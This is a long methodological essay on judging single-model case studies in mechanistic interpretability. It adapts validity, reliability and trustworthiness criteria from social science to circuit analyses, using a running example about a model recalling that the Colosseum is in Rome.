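# Judging the quality of single-model case studies in mechanistic interpretability

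## What a single-model case study is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design a network's training process instead of writing its abilities by hand, and they mostly do not understand the inner workings of the network that results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as knowing enough about the mechanisms to predict what the network will do, or to achieve some other practical aim with it, such as controlling it more precisely.

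Much of mechanistic interpretability consists of single-model case studies, which are in-depth analyses of how one particular trained network produces some behaviour (researchers use "network" and "model" interchangeably). The researchers choose a network and something it does, take measurements inside it, alter parts of it and publish an account of the computation. Medicine, education research and management research also study single cases in depth, and have developed rules for judging the quality of such studies. How far those rules apply to neural networks depends on what kind of case a network is.

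### Parts and operations

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with the input.

A competent language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for teaching these methods to non-experts, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama.) The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. It then uses the final list at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Rome" gets the highest probability.

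A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between token positions, in models of this kind only from earlier positions to later ones. In the prompt above, the model makes its prediction at the word "of", so one or more heads have to bring information about the Colosseum forward to that position.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as "Italian landmark". Researchers often look for it as a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons that is stronger when the property is present. Early researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron, but single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are no better as natural units. One response to this problem is the sparse autoencoder,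 an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At the word "Colosseum", a few dozen of the many thousands of dictionary entries might be active, and a researcher might label one of them "ancient Rome" after looking at the other texts that activate it.

A component is any part of a network that researchers can study or alter separately, such as a neuron, a head or a direction. A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit for the Colosseum prompt might include early layers that combine the four tokens into a representation of the landmark, later layers that supply its city, and heads that move the city information to the end of the sentence.

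Two operations test such an account. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the component mattered in some way. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. The researcher first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt to confirm that the answer is "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its stored counterpart. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, overwriting the state of a single layer at a single token changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

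The choice of second prompt determines what the patch locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes several options for this example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that handle the prompt's language. Using a pair of prompts that differ only in "city" and "country" locates whatever determines which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

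### From a toy network to a commercial one

Single-model case studies vary widely in the size of what they study. At the small end, one study found that a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, uses a Fourier transform to add. A mid-sized example is the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses to pick out the indirect object of a sentence. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still uses it for three of its reference tasks. At the large end, Anthropic's studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, cover a whole set of behaviours.

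Most circuit analysis examines one model, and often one checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training), as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, their argument for studying how networks develop during training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger GPT-2, or in a GPT-2 small trained from another random starting point.

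### Describing one case and seeking laws

The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband drew a distinction in 1894 that applies well to single-model case studies. Idiographic research describes one particular case, as a biographer or historian does, while nomothetic research seeks general laws, as a physicist does. The same object can be studied with either aim. For example, a doctor can write up one patient's illness or use the patient as a data point about the disease.

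Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applies the distinction to neural networks. An idiographic study may only need to list the attention heads that make up a circuit in one network, say head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. That list is nearly useless as a general claim, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and there is no reason to expect head 1 to do the same job in another network. A nomothetic claim has to specify what would count as the same circuit elsewhere, such as the same function, relative depth, or time of appearance in training.

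Papers often begin with the first aim and end with the second. For example, a study might find that certain heads in GPT-2 small move the city name to the end of the Colosseum prompt. The methods section would specify GPT-2 small, but the abstract might well say that *language models* recall facts by moving them to the end of the sentence, without any experiment to justify the broader claim. Biderman and colleagues point to a similar, older habit in which researchers study models trained mostly on English and report findings about "language models" without qualification.

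The drift is understandable. Nobody uses a tiny network that adds numbers on a clock face, so describing one has little value unless the description teaches something about other networks. The field's ambitions also encourage generalisation. Trott considers the objection that interpretability studies particular cases and has no need to generalise, and replies that researchers in its leading programme have sought "universal" circuits from early on. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further and treats general principles as a mark of a maturing science. It compares a researcher who only catalogues the features of one model to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how beetles evolved or interact.

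Describing a single model can be worthwhile even if the findings don't generalise. One set of commercial weights may serve millions of people, and an accurate account of how it handles requests for medical advice, for example, would be useful even if its successor worked quite differently. This idiographic aim, of understanding one particular case, is hardly enough to justify studying a toy network. Studies of toy networks, which have the most complete access to their model, are therefore also the ones that most need to generalise.

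### Two populations

In statistics, a population is the whole set of things that a sample is supposed to represent. A single-model case study has a population of inputs, which is all the prompts on which the network is supposed to behave as the study describes, and a population of models. Trott defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and changing any of these gives another member of the population of models. The smallest change is a new seed, the random starting point of a training run, which produces a different trained network even when the architecture and data are the same.

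Researchers usually sample the first population generously and the second not at all. Suppose a study measures how much ablating a certain kind of head lowers the probability of the right city, and averages the result over ten thousand prompts. Write the effect for network *i* and prompt *j* as μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where μ is the average over all networks of the type, aᵢ is the amount by which this network departs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the variation from prompt to prompt. If the prompts are independent, the average over *n* prompts in one network estimates μ with variance

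σ²(networks) + σ²(prompts) / n

More prompts shrink the second term but don't change the first. For example, if the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten thousand prompts give a standard error of 0.003, which is too small to see as an error bar in a figure. If the effect also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the real uncertainty about μ is about 0.1, more than thirty times as large. A single network can't be used to estimate the first term, so the error bar over prompts is correct for this network but doesn't measure uncertainty about other models.

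Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements on one unit as if they were measurements on many. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake than at ten. She puts eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth, waits a month and finds a statistically significant difference. She has shown that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed as much. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 published experiments, and in 48% of those that applied inferential statistics. He locates the fault in pairing a design with an analysis that does not suit it, since eight bags at one spot are still a good way to learn about that spot.

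Testing one network on ten thousand prompts still gives a sample of one network. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, makes the same point about a million data packets from a single simulation run, which it calls "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Some work on neural networks already follows this rule. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses the seed as its unit of inference because many interventions on one network are not independent observations.

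Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, give an idea of the size of the error in practice. They tested interpretability tools on 110 ordered pairs drawn from only eleven models, so each model appears in many pairs. The confidence intervals they computed by resampling models were two to three times as wide as those computed over pairs. A researcher with one network cannot make this correction, because every resample would contain the same network.

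How much networks differ depends on the claim being tested. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. In all of them, the heads appeared after roughly a thousand training steps, but their location in the network varied considerably from seed to seed. A study of one seed could have reported the timing and the location with equal confidence. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reruns its experiments on the available Pythia seeds rather than assuming that a result from one network will hold in another seed of the same design.

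Pseudoreplication can also occur on the input side. A language model can generate many different replies to one prompt, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does not treat those replies as independent. Treating them as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold in one of its measurements. Templates raise a related problem. Ten thousand prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in the city of" provide a good sample of landmarks but include only one way of asking about them.

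Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the ecologists' warning rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Hurlbert, replying to another critic twenty years after his first paper, points out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests. Neither point is much help to an author who studies one network and writes about all of them, because whichever test is right, the data contain no second network. One network can, on its own, show that a mechanism is possible. For example, if one transformer adds by Fourier transform, then transformers can add that way.

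### How a network differs from a patient, a school or a firm

So far a network looks like any other single case, but it is much easier to study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists the advantages of studying networks over brains, and most of these advantages are even greater when the comparison is with a school or a firm. The researcher can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as she likes, without recording noise, and can read off every connection and its strength, whereas someone who studies a firm sees only the meetings she gets into and the documents she is given.

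She can also ablate any neuron, set it to any value, or edit the weights and then restore the original, as often as she likes and without an ethics board's approval. *Mechanistic?* (2024) argues that researchers can study networks more rigorously than the human brain because they can perform such causal interventions. A patient has only one history, so nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day, but a researcher can start a network's treated and untreated runs from exactly the same state.

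A network is easy to copy, so a second laboratory can examine the same one, whereas two neuroscientists can never study the same neuron for long. But studying more copies doesn't show whether a finding holds for other networks, because all copies of one set of weights count as a single case. A new case requires a new training run.

Two of these advantages need qualifying. Full access requires the model's weights, which companies do not publish for most commercial models, so outsiders cannot repeat or contest a study of those models at the level of components. And a rerun gives exactly the same results only if every step of the analysis does. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a paper on misleading interventions, reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor. Several of its detection scores, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,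 moved by as much as 0.21. The paper attributes the change to numerical steps in its analysis that came out differently on the new hardware.

Case studies of networks lack a check that case studies of people have. A patient, a teacher or a manager can read what the researcher has written and dispute it. People are often wrong about their own reasons, so their agreement proves little, but their objections regularly expose misreadings that the researcher would not have found alone. A researcher can ask a chatbot how it arrived at "Rome", but the reply is another output of the same network. It needs explaining as much as the first, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the earlier answer. If a researcher wrongly labels a head "moves the city forward", the label therefore stays until an experiment or another researcher shows that it is wrong.

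## Two sets of criteria: validity and trustworthiness

Social scientists have two established sets of criteria for judging whether a study supports its conclusions. The older set developed around experiments, and its main terms are validity and reliability. The newer set, grouped under the word "trustworthiness", dates from the early 1980s and comes from researchers who study people through interviews and long observation. Both sets were developed in research on people, so each needs some adjusting before anyone can use it on a neural network.

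### Validity and reliability

*Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a textbook chapter on experiments by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is therefore a property of conclusions, not methods. A randomised experiment, which assigns treatments by chance, can still lead to a false conclusion if too many participants drop out of one group. The chapter opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to unintended cues about when to start and stop. Hans did tap out the answers, but the inference that he could do arithmetic was false. Similarly, a language model that answers "Rome" when asked where the Colosseum is might give that answer for any ancient-sounding building.

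The psychologist Donald Campbell defined the two best-known types of validity in 1957. Internal validity concerns whether the experimental treatment made a difference in the specific case under study, and external validity concerns the populations, settings and variables to which the effect generalises. Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in GPT-2 small and the model stops outputting "Rome". Internal validity then concerns whether the ablation caused the change in this network and on these prompts, while external validity concerns whether similar heads have the same function for other landmarks or in other networks.

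In 1979 Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four types. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the supposed cause and effect vary together. Construct validity concerns the general names that researchers give to what they manipulated and measured. "City-moving head", "factual recall" and "language model" are such names, and each can be wrong even when the measurements are correct. Improving one type of validity can also weaken another. Shadish and colleagues point out that a more varied group of participants helps external validity but makes an effect harder to detect. Similarly, using only one prompt template makes the effect of an ablation easier to measure but harder to generalise.

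Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, treat internal validity as the minimum an experiment needs to be interpretable, and list eight threats to it. Some of these threats hardly arise for a network with fixed weights. History (other events between two measurements), maturation (subjects growing older, hungrier or more bored) and testing (a first test that changes the score on a second) all require a subject that changes over time.

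The threats that come from measurement and selection remain:

- **Instrumentation** is a change in the measuring device between measurements. A researcher who retrains a sparse autoencoder halfway through a study has changed the device.
- **Statistical regression** is the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average on a second measurement. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher scores them all on fifty prompts and keeps the top three, those three will probably score lower on fresh prompts.
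- **Differential loss** occurs when more cases drop out of one comparison group than another. A researcher who compares famous with obscure landmarks, and discards every prompt the model gets wrong, will lose mostly obscure ones. The obscure landmarks that remain will be unusually easy.

In a "one-shot case study", researchers examine a single group once, after some treatment. Campbell and Stanley judge this design to be "of almost no scientific value" because it contains no comparison. This criticism does not apply to ablation studies, which compare the same network with and without a component. Campbell and Stanley consider before-and-after comparisons on one group weak evidence in schools, but accept them for much of physical science, where experimenters can isolate their object almost completely. A network is at least as easy to isolate. The criticism of one-shot studies does apply to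 studies that only describe activations, and to claims about the effects of a certain kind of training when the study includes no network trained differently.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to defend a claim about what a test measures. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Researchers can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting it. But once someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. In further imagined studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people perform under electric shock and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career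 aims, which counts against ambition. The whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, supports the name "anxiety".

A feature labelled "ancient Rome" needs the same kind of support. It should be active on texts about gladiators and the Senate, and strengthening it should push the model's output towards Roman subjects. It should also stay inactive on texts about modern Rome or ancient Athens. If it responds to Athens too, "classical antiquity" is a better label. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to do this kind of testing, so nobody knows whether many popular measures have construct validity.

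Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to start from a poor criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. The thermometer then gave more regular results, and people came to trust it over touch. A researcher can likewise use their impression of the texts that activate a feature as a first criterion, as long as later measurements can override it.

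Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. It sets an upper limit on validity: as Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, notes, an instrument's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. To see why, write each score X as a true value T plus an error E that is unrelated to anything else. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

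reliability = var(T) / var(X)

The correlation between X and T is the square root of this share, and X cannot correlate more strongly than that with any other quantity. Suppose a researcher scores the importance of every head on two random halves of the prompts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.49. Scores from either half can correlate at most 0.7 with the quantity they are supposed to measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because a deterministic program gives the same number every time even if it measures the wrong thing.

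### Trustworthiness

Guba mainly wanted to replace these criteria for what he called naturalistic inquiry, where an investigator typically spends a long time in a real setting, such as a school, and lets the questions and the theory emerge from what she finds there. He argued that researchers must establish the truth value, applicability, consistency and neutrality of any inquiry. Experimenters use internal validity, external validity, reliability and objectivity, respectively, as their criteria. For naturalistic inquiry, Guba proposed credibility, transferability, dependability and confirmability instead. He and Yvonna Lincoln developed the scheme in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), and Shenton (2004), in *Strategies for ensuring trustworthiness in qualitative research projects*, reports that many researchers have accepted it.

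The new terms also changed what a study has to achieve. A credible account matches how the people in the study see their own situation. A transferable one describes the case fully enough for readers to compare it with their own. UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a teaching page based on the 1985 book, explains that the reader who wants to use a finding elsewhere, rather than the researcher, has to show that it applies there. Dependability allows results to change between repeats if the researcher can trace the change to a source, such as an error, a real change in the setting or a better understanding of it. Confirmability judges neutrality by whether the data support each interpretation, rather than by whether the researcher is neutral.

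Lincoln and Guba attached techniques to each criterion. Prolonged engagement means staying long enough for people to get used to the researcher and for the researcher to test her first impressions. Guba suggests looking at her journal, because if she still describes the local people the same way after six months, she has probably learned nothing. Triangulation means checking a claim with different sources, methods, investigators or theories. *Extension Evaluation Matters*, an evaluation guide, includes negative case analysis in its list of the 1985 techniques. This means looking for cases that contradict the account and revising it to deal with them.

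Member checking means taking data and interpretations back to the people they came from. Thick description is a detailed account of the case and its context. An audit trail is a record of data, notes and decisions that an outside auditor can use to check the process and the conclusions. Guba calls member checking the most important step, and can't imagine anyone trusting a study that has neither member checks nor triangulation. He doesn't say how much of either is enough, and expects researchers to learn that from experience.

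The table follows Guba's pairing and adds construct validity, which has no partner in his scheme.

| Question | Experimental criterion | Qualitative criterion | Qualitative technique | Nearest counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the account true of this case? | Internal validity | Credibility | Prolonged engagement | Long work with one network on varied inputs; no counterpart to letting people get used to an observer |
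| | | | Triangulation | Testing one claim with methods that go wrong for different reasons, such as patching and reading the weights |
| | | | Negative case analysis | Searching for prompts on which the account predicts the wrong output |
| | | | Peer debriefing | The same: a colleague outside the project questions the account |
| | | | Referential adequacy (keeping raw material for later checks) | Prompts kept out of the analysis until the account is final |
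| | | | Member checking | None |
| Does it apply elsewhere? | External validity | Transferability | Thick description | The exact weights, the prompts and the details of training |
| | | | Purposive sampling (choosing cases that differ widely) | Choosing prompts, and networks where possible, for their variety |
| Would a repeat agree? | Reliability | Dependability | Audit trail, as a record of the process | Code, settings and a dated log of decisions |
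| Do the conclusions come from the data? | Objectivity | Confirmability | Audit trail, as support for the conclusions | Stored outputs that link each claim to a measurement |
| | | | Reflexivity (a journal of the researcher's own assumptions) | Predictions written down before each experiment |
| Does the name fit? | Construct validity | None in Guba's scheme | None | Testing a label both where it predicts activity and where it predicts none |

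### Do the reasons for replacing validity hold for a network?

Guba compares the assumptions behind naturalistic inquiry to the axioms of a geometry. Euclid's axioms work well for objects on the scale of the earth and Lobachevsky's work better for astronomical distances, so researchers should choose the set that fits what they study. He thinks the naturalistic assumptions fit human behaviour, but allows that investigators may be able to stay neutral about physical or chemical phenomena. By his standard, the case for replacing validity in studies of neural networks depends on whether networks are more like human behaviour or more like physical and chemical phenomena.

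One assumption is that social facts exist chiefly in people's minds, so there are as many realities as there are people. A school's "discipline problem" may be one thing to the head teacher and another to the pupils. A network's activations, by contrast, are the same numbers for everyone who reads them. Two researchers can still disagree about what an attention head does, but this doesn't require more than one reality. One of them may be wrong, they may be describing the head at different levels of detail, or the evidence so far may fit both accounts.

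Guba also objects to manipulating one factor at a time, because he thinks the parts of a social situation are so closely connected that singling one out ruins the whole. This objection doesn't rule out all experiments on networks, since researchers can change one activation and then restore it. But his complaint that experimenters treat variables as independent when they are related in nature can still apply to interpretability research. Suppose the features "ancient Rome" and "Italian landmark" are almost always active together. Strengthening one while holding the other at zero creates a combination that ordinary text may never produce, and the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

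People also react to being studied, and researchers react to them. This assumption fits a network worst. Recording an activation doesn't change it, and the network has no memory of earlier experiments unless the researcher includes it in the input. A prompt that looks like a test can get an unusual response, but that is an effect of the prompt, which the researcher can vary.

Guba holds that human behaviour depends too much on context for general laws, and cites the psychologist Lee Cronbach's view that generalisations decay over time as radioactive substances do. A correct finding about one fixed set of weights stays correct, though it may lose its practical interest when a company replaces the model. Researchers have to test whether the finding also holds for the replacement, because Guba's assumption about context can't settle that in advance.

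The reason that applies best to interpretability is that the researcher is part of the instrument. Naturalistic researchers use their own perception and judgement to collect data, and Guba argues that even formal methods reflect the predispositions of the people who choose them. An interpretability researcher chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the score above which a component counts as part of the circuit. She then names a feature after reading some of the texts that activate it. The name may reflect what she expected to find, even if every number in the study is exact. A language model can write the name instead, but it can also get it wrong.

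So most of the philosophy behind Guba's criteria doesn't hold for networks. He ties the criteria closely to it, and even calls it inappropriate to apply the experimental criteria to a naturalistic study under any circumstances. But he also writes that either approach can use quantitative or qualitative methods, and he advises researchers to mix practices from both. Most of the techniques can be justified without assuming multiple realities.

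Triangulation, for example, means checking a claim with more than one method. Suppose a false claim about an attention head has a one in five chance of passing a patching test and the same chance of passing a test based on the head's weights. If the two tests err independently, the claim has a one in twenty-five chance of passing both. If both tests depend on the same badly chosen prompts, the chance may still be close to one in five. This reasoning applies to anything researchers can measure in more than one way.

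The audit trail can be defended in a similar way. Suppose a researcher tries twenty ways of scoring an attention head that does nothing, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she publishes only that result, it will look sound. Statistical conclusion validity covers this error in principle, but readers can only detect it if they have a record of the other nineteen attempts.

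Member checking is the main trustworthiness technique that can't be used on a network, because there are no participants to consult. Guba defines credibility by agreement with participants' perceptions, so credibility in his sense doesn't apply either. The researcher can only judge whether the account matches the network's computation, which is a question of internal validity.

Dependability adds to reliability by also considering whether researchers can explain why a result changed. The GPT-2 detection scores failed to repeat on a different graphics processor, but the researchers could explain the shift. Readers learn more from an instability when they know its source.

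### Social scientists who kept validity

Some qualitative researchers never accepted the replacement of reliability and validity with trustworthiness. Morse, Barrett and colleagues (2002), in *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research*, argue that it shifted attention from doing a study well to having reviewers certify it afterwards, when it is too late to correct a serious mistake. They also think a separate vocabulary cuts qualitative research off from mainstream science and encourages people to assume that such research must be unreliable and invalid.

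They criticise two of the best-known techniques. They argue that an audit trail records a researcher's decisions but does little to show whether those decisions were good, and that member checks are more often a threat to validity than a way of establishing it. Findings usually combine and abstract from many participants, so no individual has reason to recognise herself in them, and a researcher who wants everyone's agreement may settle for bare description. If this criticism is right, a network study loses less by having no member checks than Guba would think. More than a decade later, *Critical Analysis of Strategies for Determining Rigor in Qualitative Inquiry* (2015) still argued that nobody had critically examined the trustworthiness techniques.

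Morse and colleagues want researchers to verify their work as they go by matching the method to the question, looking for negative cases, alternating between data collection and analysis, and sampling until new cases add nothing. They also want researchers to drop poorly supported ideas, however exciting they first seemed.

This advice suits networks well because a new test may take minutes, while a new round of interviews takes weeks. A researcher who finds on the first day that her "city-moving" head is equally active on recipes can change her hypothesis before she builds a circuit around it. The speed is also a risk, because if she revises her account after every failure, it will eventually fit all the prompts she has tried, and those prompts can no longer test it. She needs to test it on prompts she has not yet looked at, which is the purpose of Guba's referential adequacy.

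Robert Yin, a leading writer on case study methods, also keeps the older terms. His four tests for case studies are construct validity, internal validity, external validity and reliability. Morse and colleagues place him among those who think that validity and reliability apply to all research, because all research seeks plausible explanations. Yin's tests match Guba's experimental list, except that Yin has construct validity in place of objectivity. A study of a network needs both construct validity and objectivity, because an unbiased researcher can still mislabel a component, and a biased choice of prompts can spoil a study even when its labels are modest and accurate.

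The dispute is partly about what a case study is. Ruzzene (2014), in *Using Case Studies in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes two views. On the older view, a case study is a weak experiment or a statistical study with a sample of one, used only when nothing better is possible. Campbell once dismissed case studies in this way, though he later softened his position. On the newer view, which Ruzzene favours, a case study is a distinct form of research, valuable for its detailed analysis of events in their context, and should be judged by its own standards.

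Ruzzene's complaint against the older view is weaker for neural networks. In social science, judging a case study by experimental standards often means faulting the researcher for lacking controls that nobody could have had. Researchers who ablate heads and patch activations are running experiments and can include controls, so they have no good excuse for omitting them.

### A validity framework for circuits

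Mechanistic Validity, a website whose main pages have no byline or date, adapts the experimental family to claims that a particular component of a model performs a particular computation. According to the site's *The Five Validity Types*, the framework keeps construct, internal and external validity and adds measurement and interpretive validity. Measurement validity covers whether the instrument is trustworthy, including its reliability. Interpretive validity covers whether the evidence supports the researchers' account of the mechanism. The five types contain 27 criteria in total.

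Checking measurement validity can overturn a result that looks good in isolation. One common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which swapping an activation between inputs changes the output as the account predicts. The site gives the example of a score of 0.48 where random vectors scored 0.44, so almost all of the apparent success required no insight into the network.

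Interpretive validity addresses the error of inferring what a component does from evidence that it matters. Ablation can show that a head matters to the model's answer, but the claim that the head "moves names" describes an algorithm, so it requires evidence about what information the head carries. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* calls this inference the most common misuse of interpretability evidence.

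The framework gives no overall score because it does not allow strong evidence of one type to make up for missing evidence of another. Its verdicts range from "proposed" to "validated", and a claim must satisfy all five types of validity to count as "validated". According to *The Five Validity Types*, no published paper has done so, and most published circuits fall between "causally suggestive" and "triangulated". This verdict on the whole literature is anonymous and deserves little weight by itself, but readers can check it by applying the criteria to a paper themselves.

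Readers may be confused by the verdicts because two pages order them differently. *The Five Validity Types* ranks "mechanistically supported" above "triangulated" and requires evidence of external validity for the higher verdict. *Design Principles* treats "mechanistically supported" as an ordinary verdict for work on one model and one task, and reserves "triangulated" for claims with evidence from several tasks or model sizes. A careful study of GPT-2 small could therefore qualify as "mechanistically supported" under *Design Principles* but not under *The Five Validity Types*. Until the site's definitions agree, the underlying list of criteria is more useful than the verdicts.

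The site also uses external validity in an unusual sense, based on pharmacology. One criterion is whether a stronger intervention has a larger effect, as a larger dose of a drug might. Researchers can test that in a single network, and of the six external criteria, only generalisation across architectures plainly requires a second network. A paper could therefore report good results on most of the criteria without any evidence that its findings hold for other models.

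The framework treats disagreement between methods much as qualitative researchers do. When two methods selected almost entirely different components for the same circuit, *Design Principles* recommended reporting the disagreement as a main result instead of choosing the more convenient method. One method may be faulty, the two may respond to different real properties, or the definition of the circuit may be too vague. Guba wanted triangulation to expose such conflicts and expected researchers to explain them.

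The 27 criteria include reliability and the exclusion of alternative explanations, but none requires a record of the researcher's choices. A paper that reported its only analysis and a paper that reported the best of twenty could therefore satisfy the same criteria. Confirmability, the qualitative criterion that deals most directly with the researcher's influence, would distinguish between them.

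## How published papers argue for their claims

A reader has to work out what a paper claims before applying any of these criteria. "The model represents the Colosseum's city" is a much weaker claim than "language models recall facts by moving them to the end of the sentence", and good evidence for the first may offer little support for the second.

### Five kinds of claim

Most claims in single-model case studies fall into five kinds. The table shows a claim of each kind from the Colosseum example, the evidence papers usually offer for it, and one way the claim could still be false.

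| Claim | Colosseum example | Usual evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exists in the model | The activations at "Colosseum" represent Rome | A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can recover the city, or a feature is active on texts about Rome | The information is there, but the model never uses it |
| This part matters | A certain head affects the answer | Ablating or patching the head makes "Rome" less likely | The ablation disrupts later layers that don't normally depend on the head |
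| This part does this job | The head moves the city to the end of the prompt | Patching in the head's output from the Eiffel Tower prompt changes the answer to "Paris" | The head moves the landmark's identity, and later layers look up the city |
| This is the whole algorithm | Twelve heads produce the answer between them | The circuit has high faithfulness, which means that it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own | A different set of heads does equally well |
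| Models in general do this | Language models recall facts this way | Researchers find the same thing in other networks | The networks they tried share an architecture or training data that other models lack |

A claim about models in general can generalise any of the other four kinds of claim. Trott's result on Pythia generalises a claim about existence, since heads that attend to the preceding token appeared in every seed he examined. How much those heads matter could still vary widely between networks.

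### Grading evidence by model size

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) is a good early example of matching confidence to evidence. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the name "Vespasian", split into the tokens "Vesp" and "asian", the head makes "asian" more likely the next time "Vesp" appears. The paper argues that such heads may be the main source of in-context learning, which it measures as the improvement in a model's predictions from early to late in a text.

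"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers six lines of evidence that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers. One is that the heads form at the same point in training as a sudden jump in in-context learning, which shows up as a bump in the training loss. This is only a correlation, because something else could develop at that point and cause the jump. The researchers therefore changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed, and the jump shifted with them. This is stronger evidence, although the change could also have shifted some third thing that both depend on.

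The abstract describes the evidence as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, and as correlational for larger models that also have MLP layers (layers that process information within each token position). The hypothesis covers transformers of any size, but the evidence is weakest for the models people actually use. A reader can learn this from the abstract alone, which is unusual and helpful.

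### Case studies as existence proofs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that particular mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

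The main tool in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output. To draw it, the researchers first train a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons in Claude's MLP layers. For each prompt, they copy Claude's attention patterns and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. They then trace how the active features influence one another, drop the minor connections, and manually group features with related meanings.

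In one example, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contains both a route through "Texas" features and a more direct one. But the graph describes the replacement model, so it only provides a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland made Claude answer "Sacramento".

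The swap is good evidence that the "Texas" features work as their label suggests, because it produced a specific new answer that the researchers could predict. Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The researchers also chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the result.

Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence for the graph. The intervention technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph's direct connections predict. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

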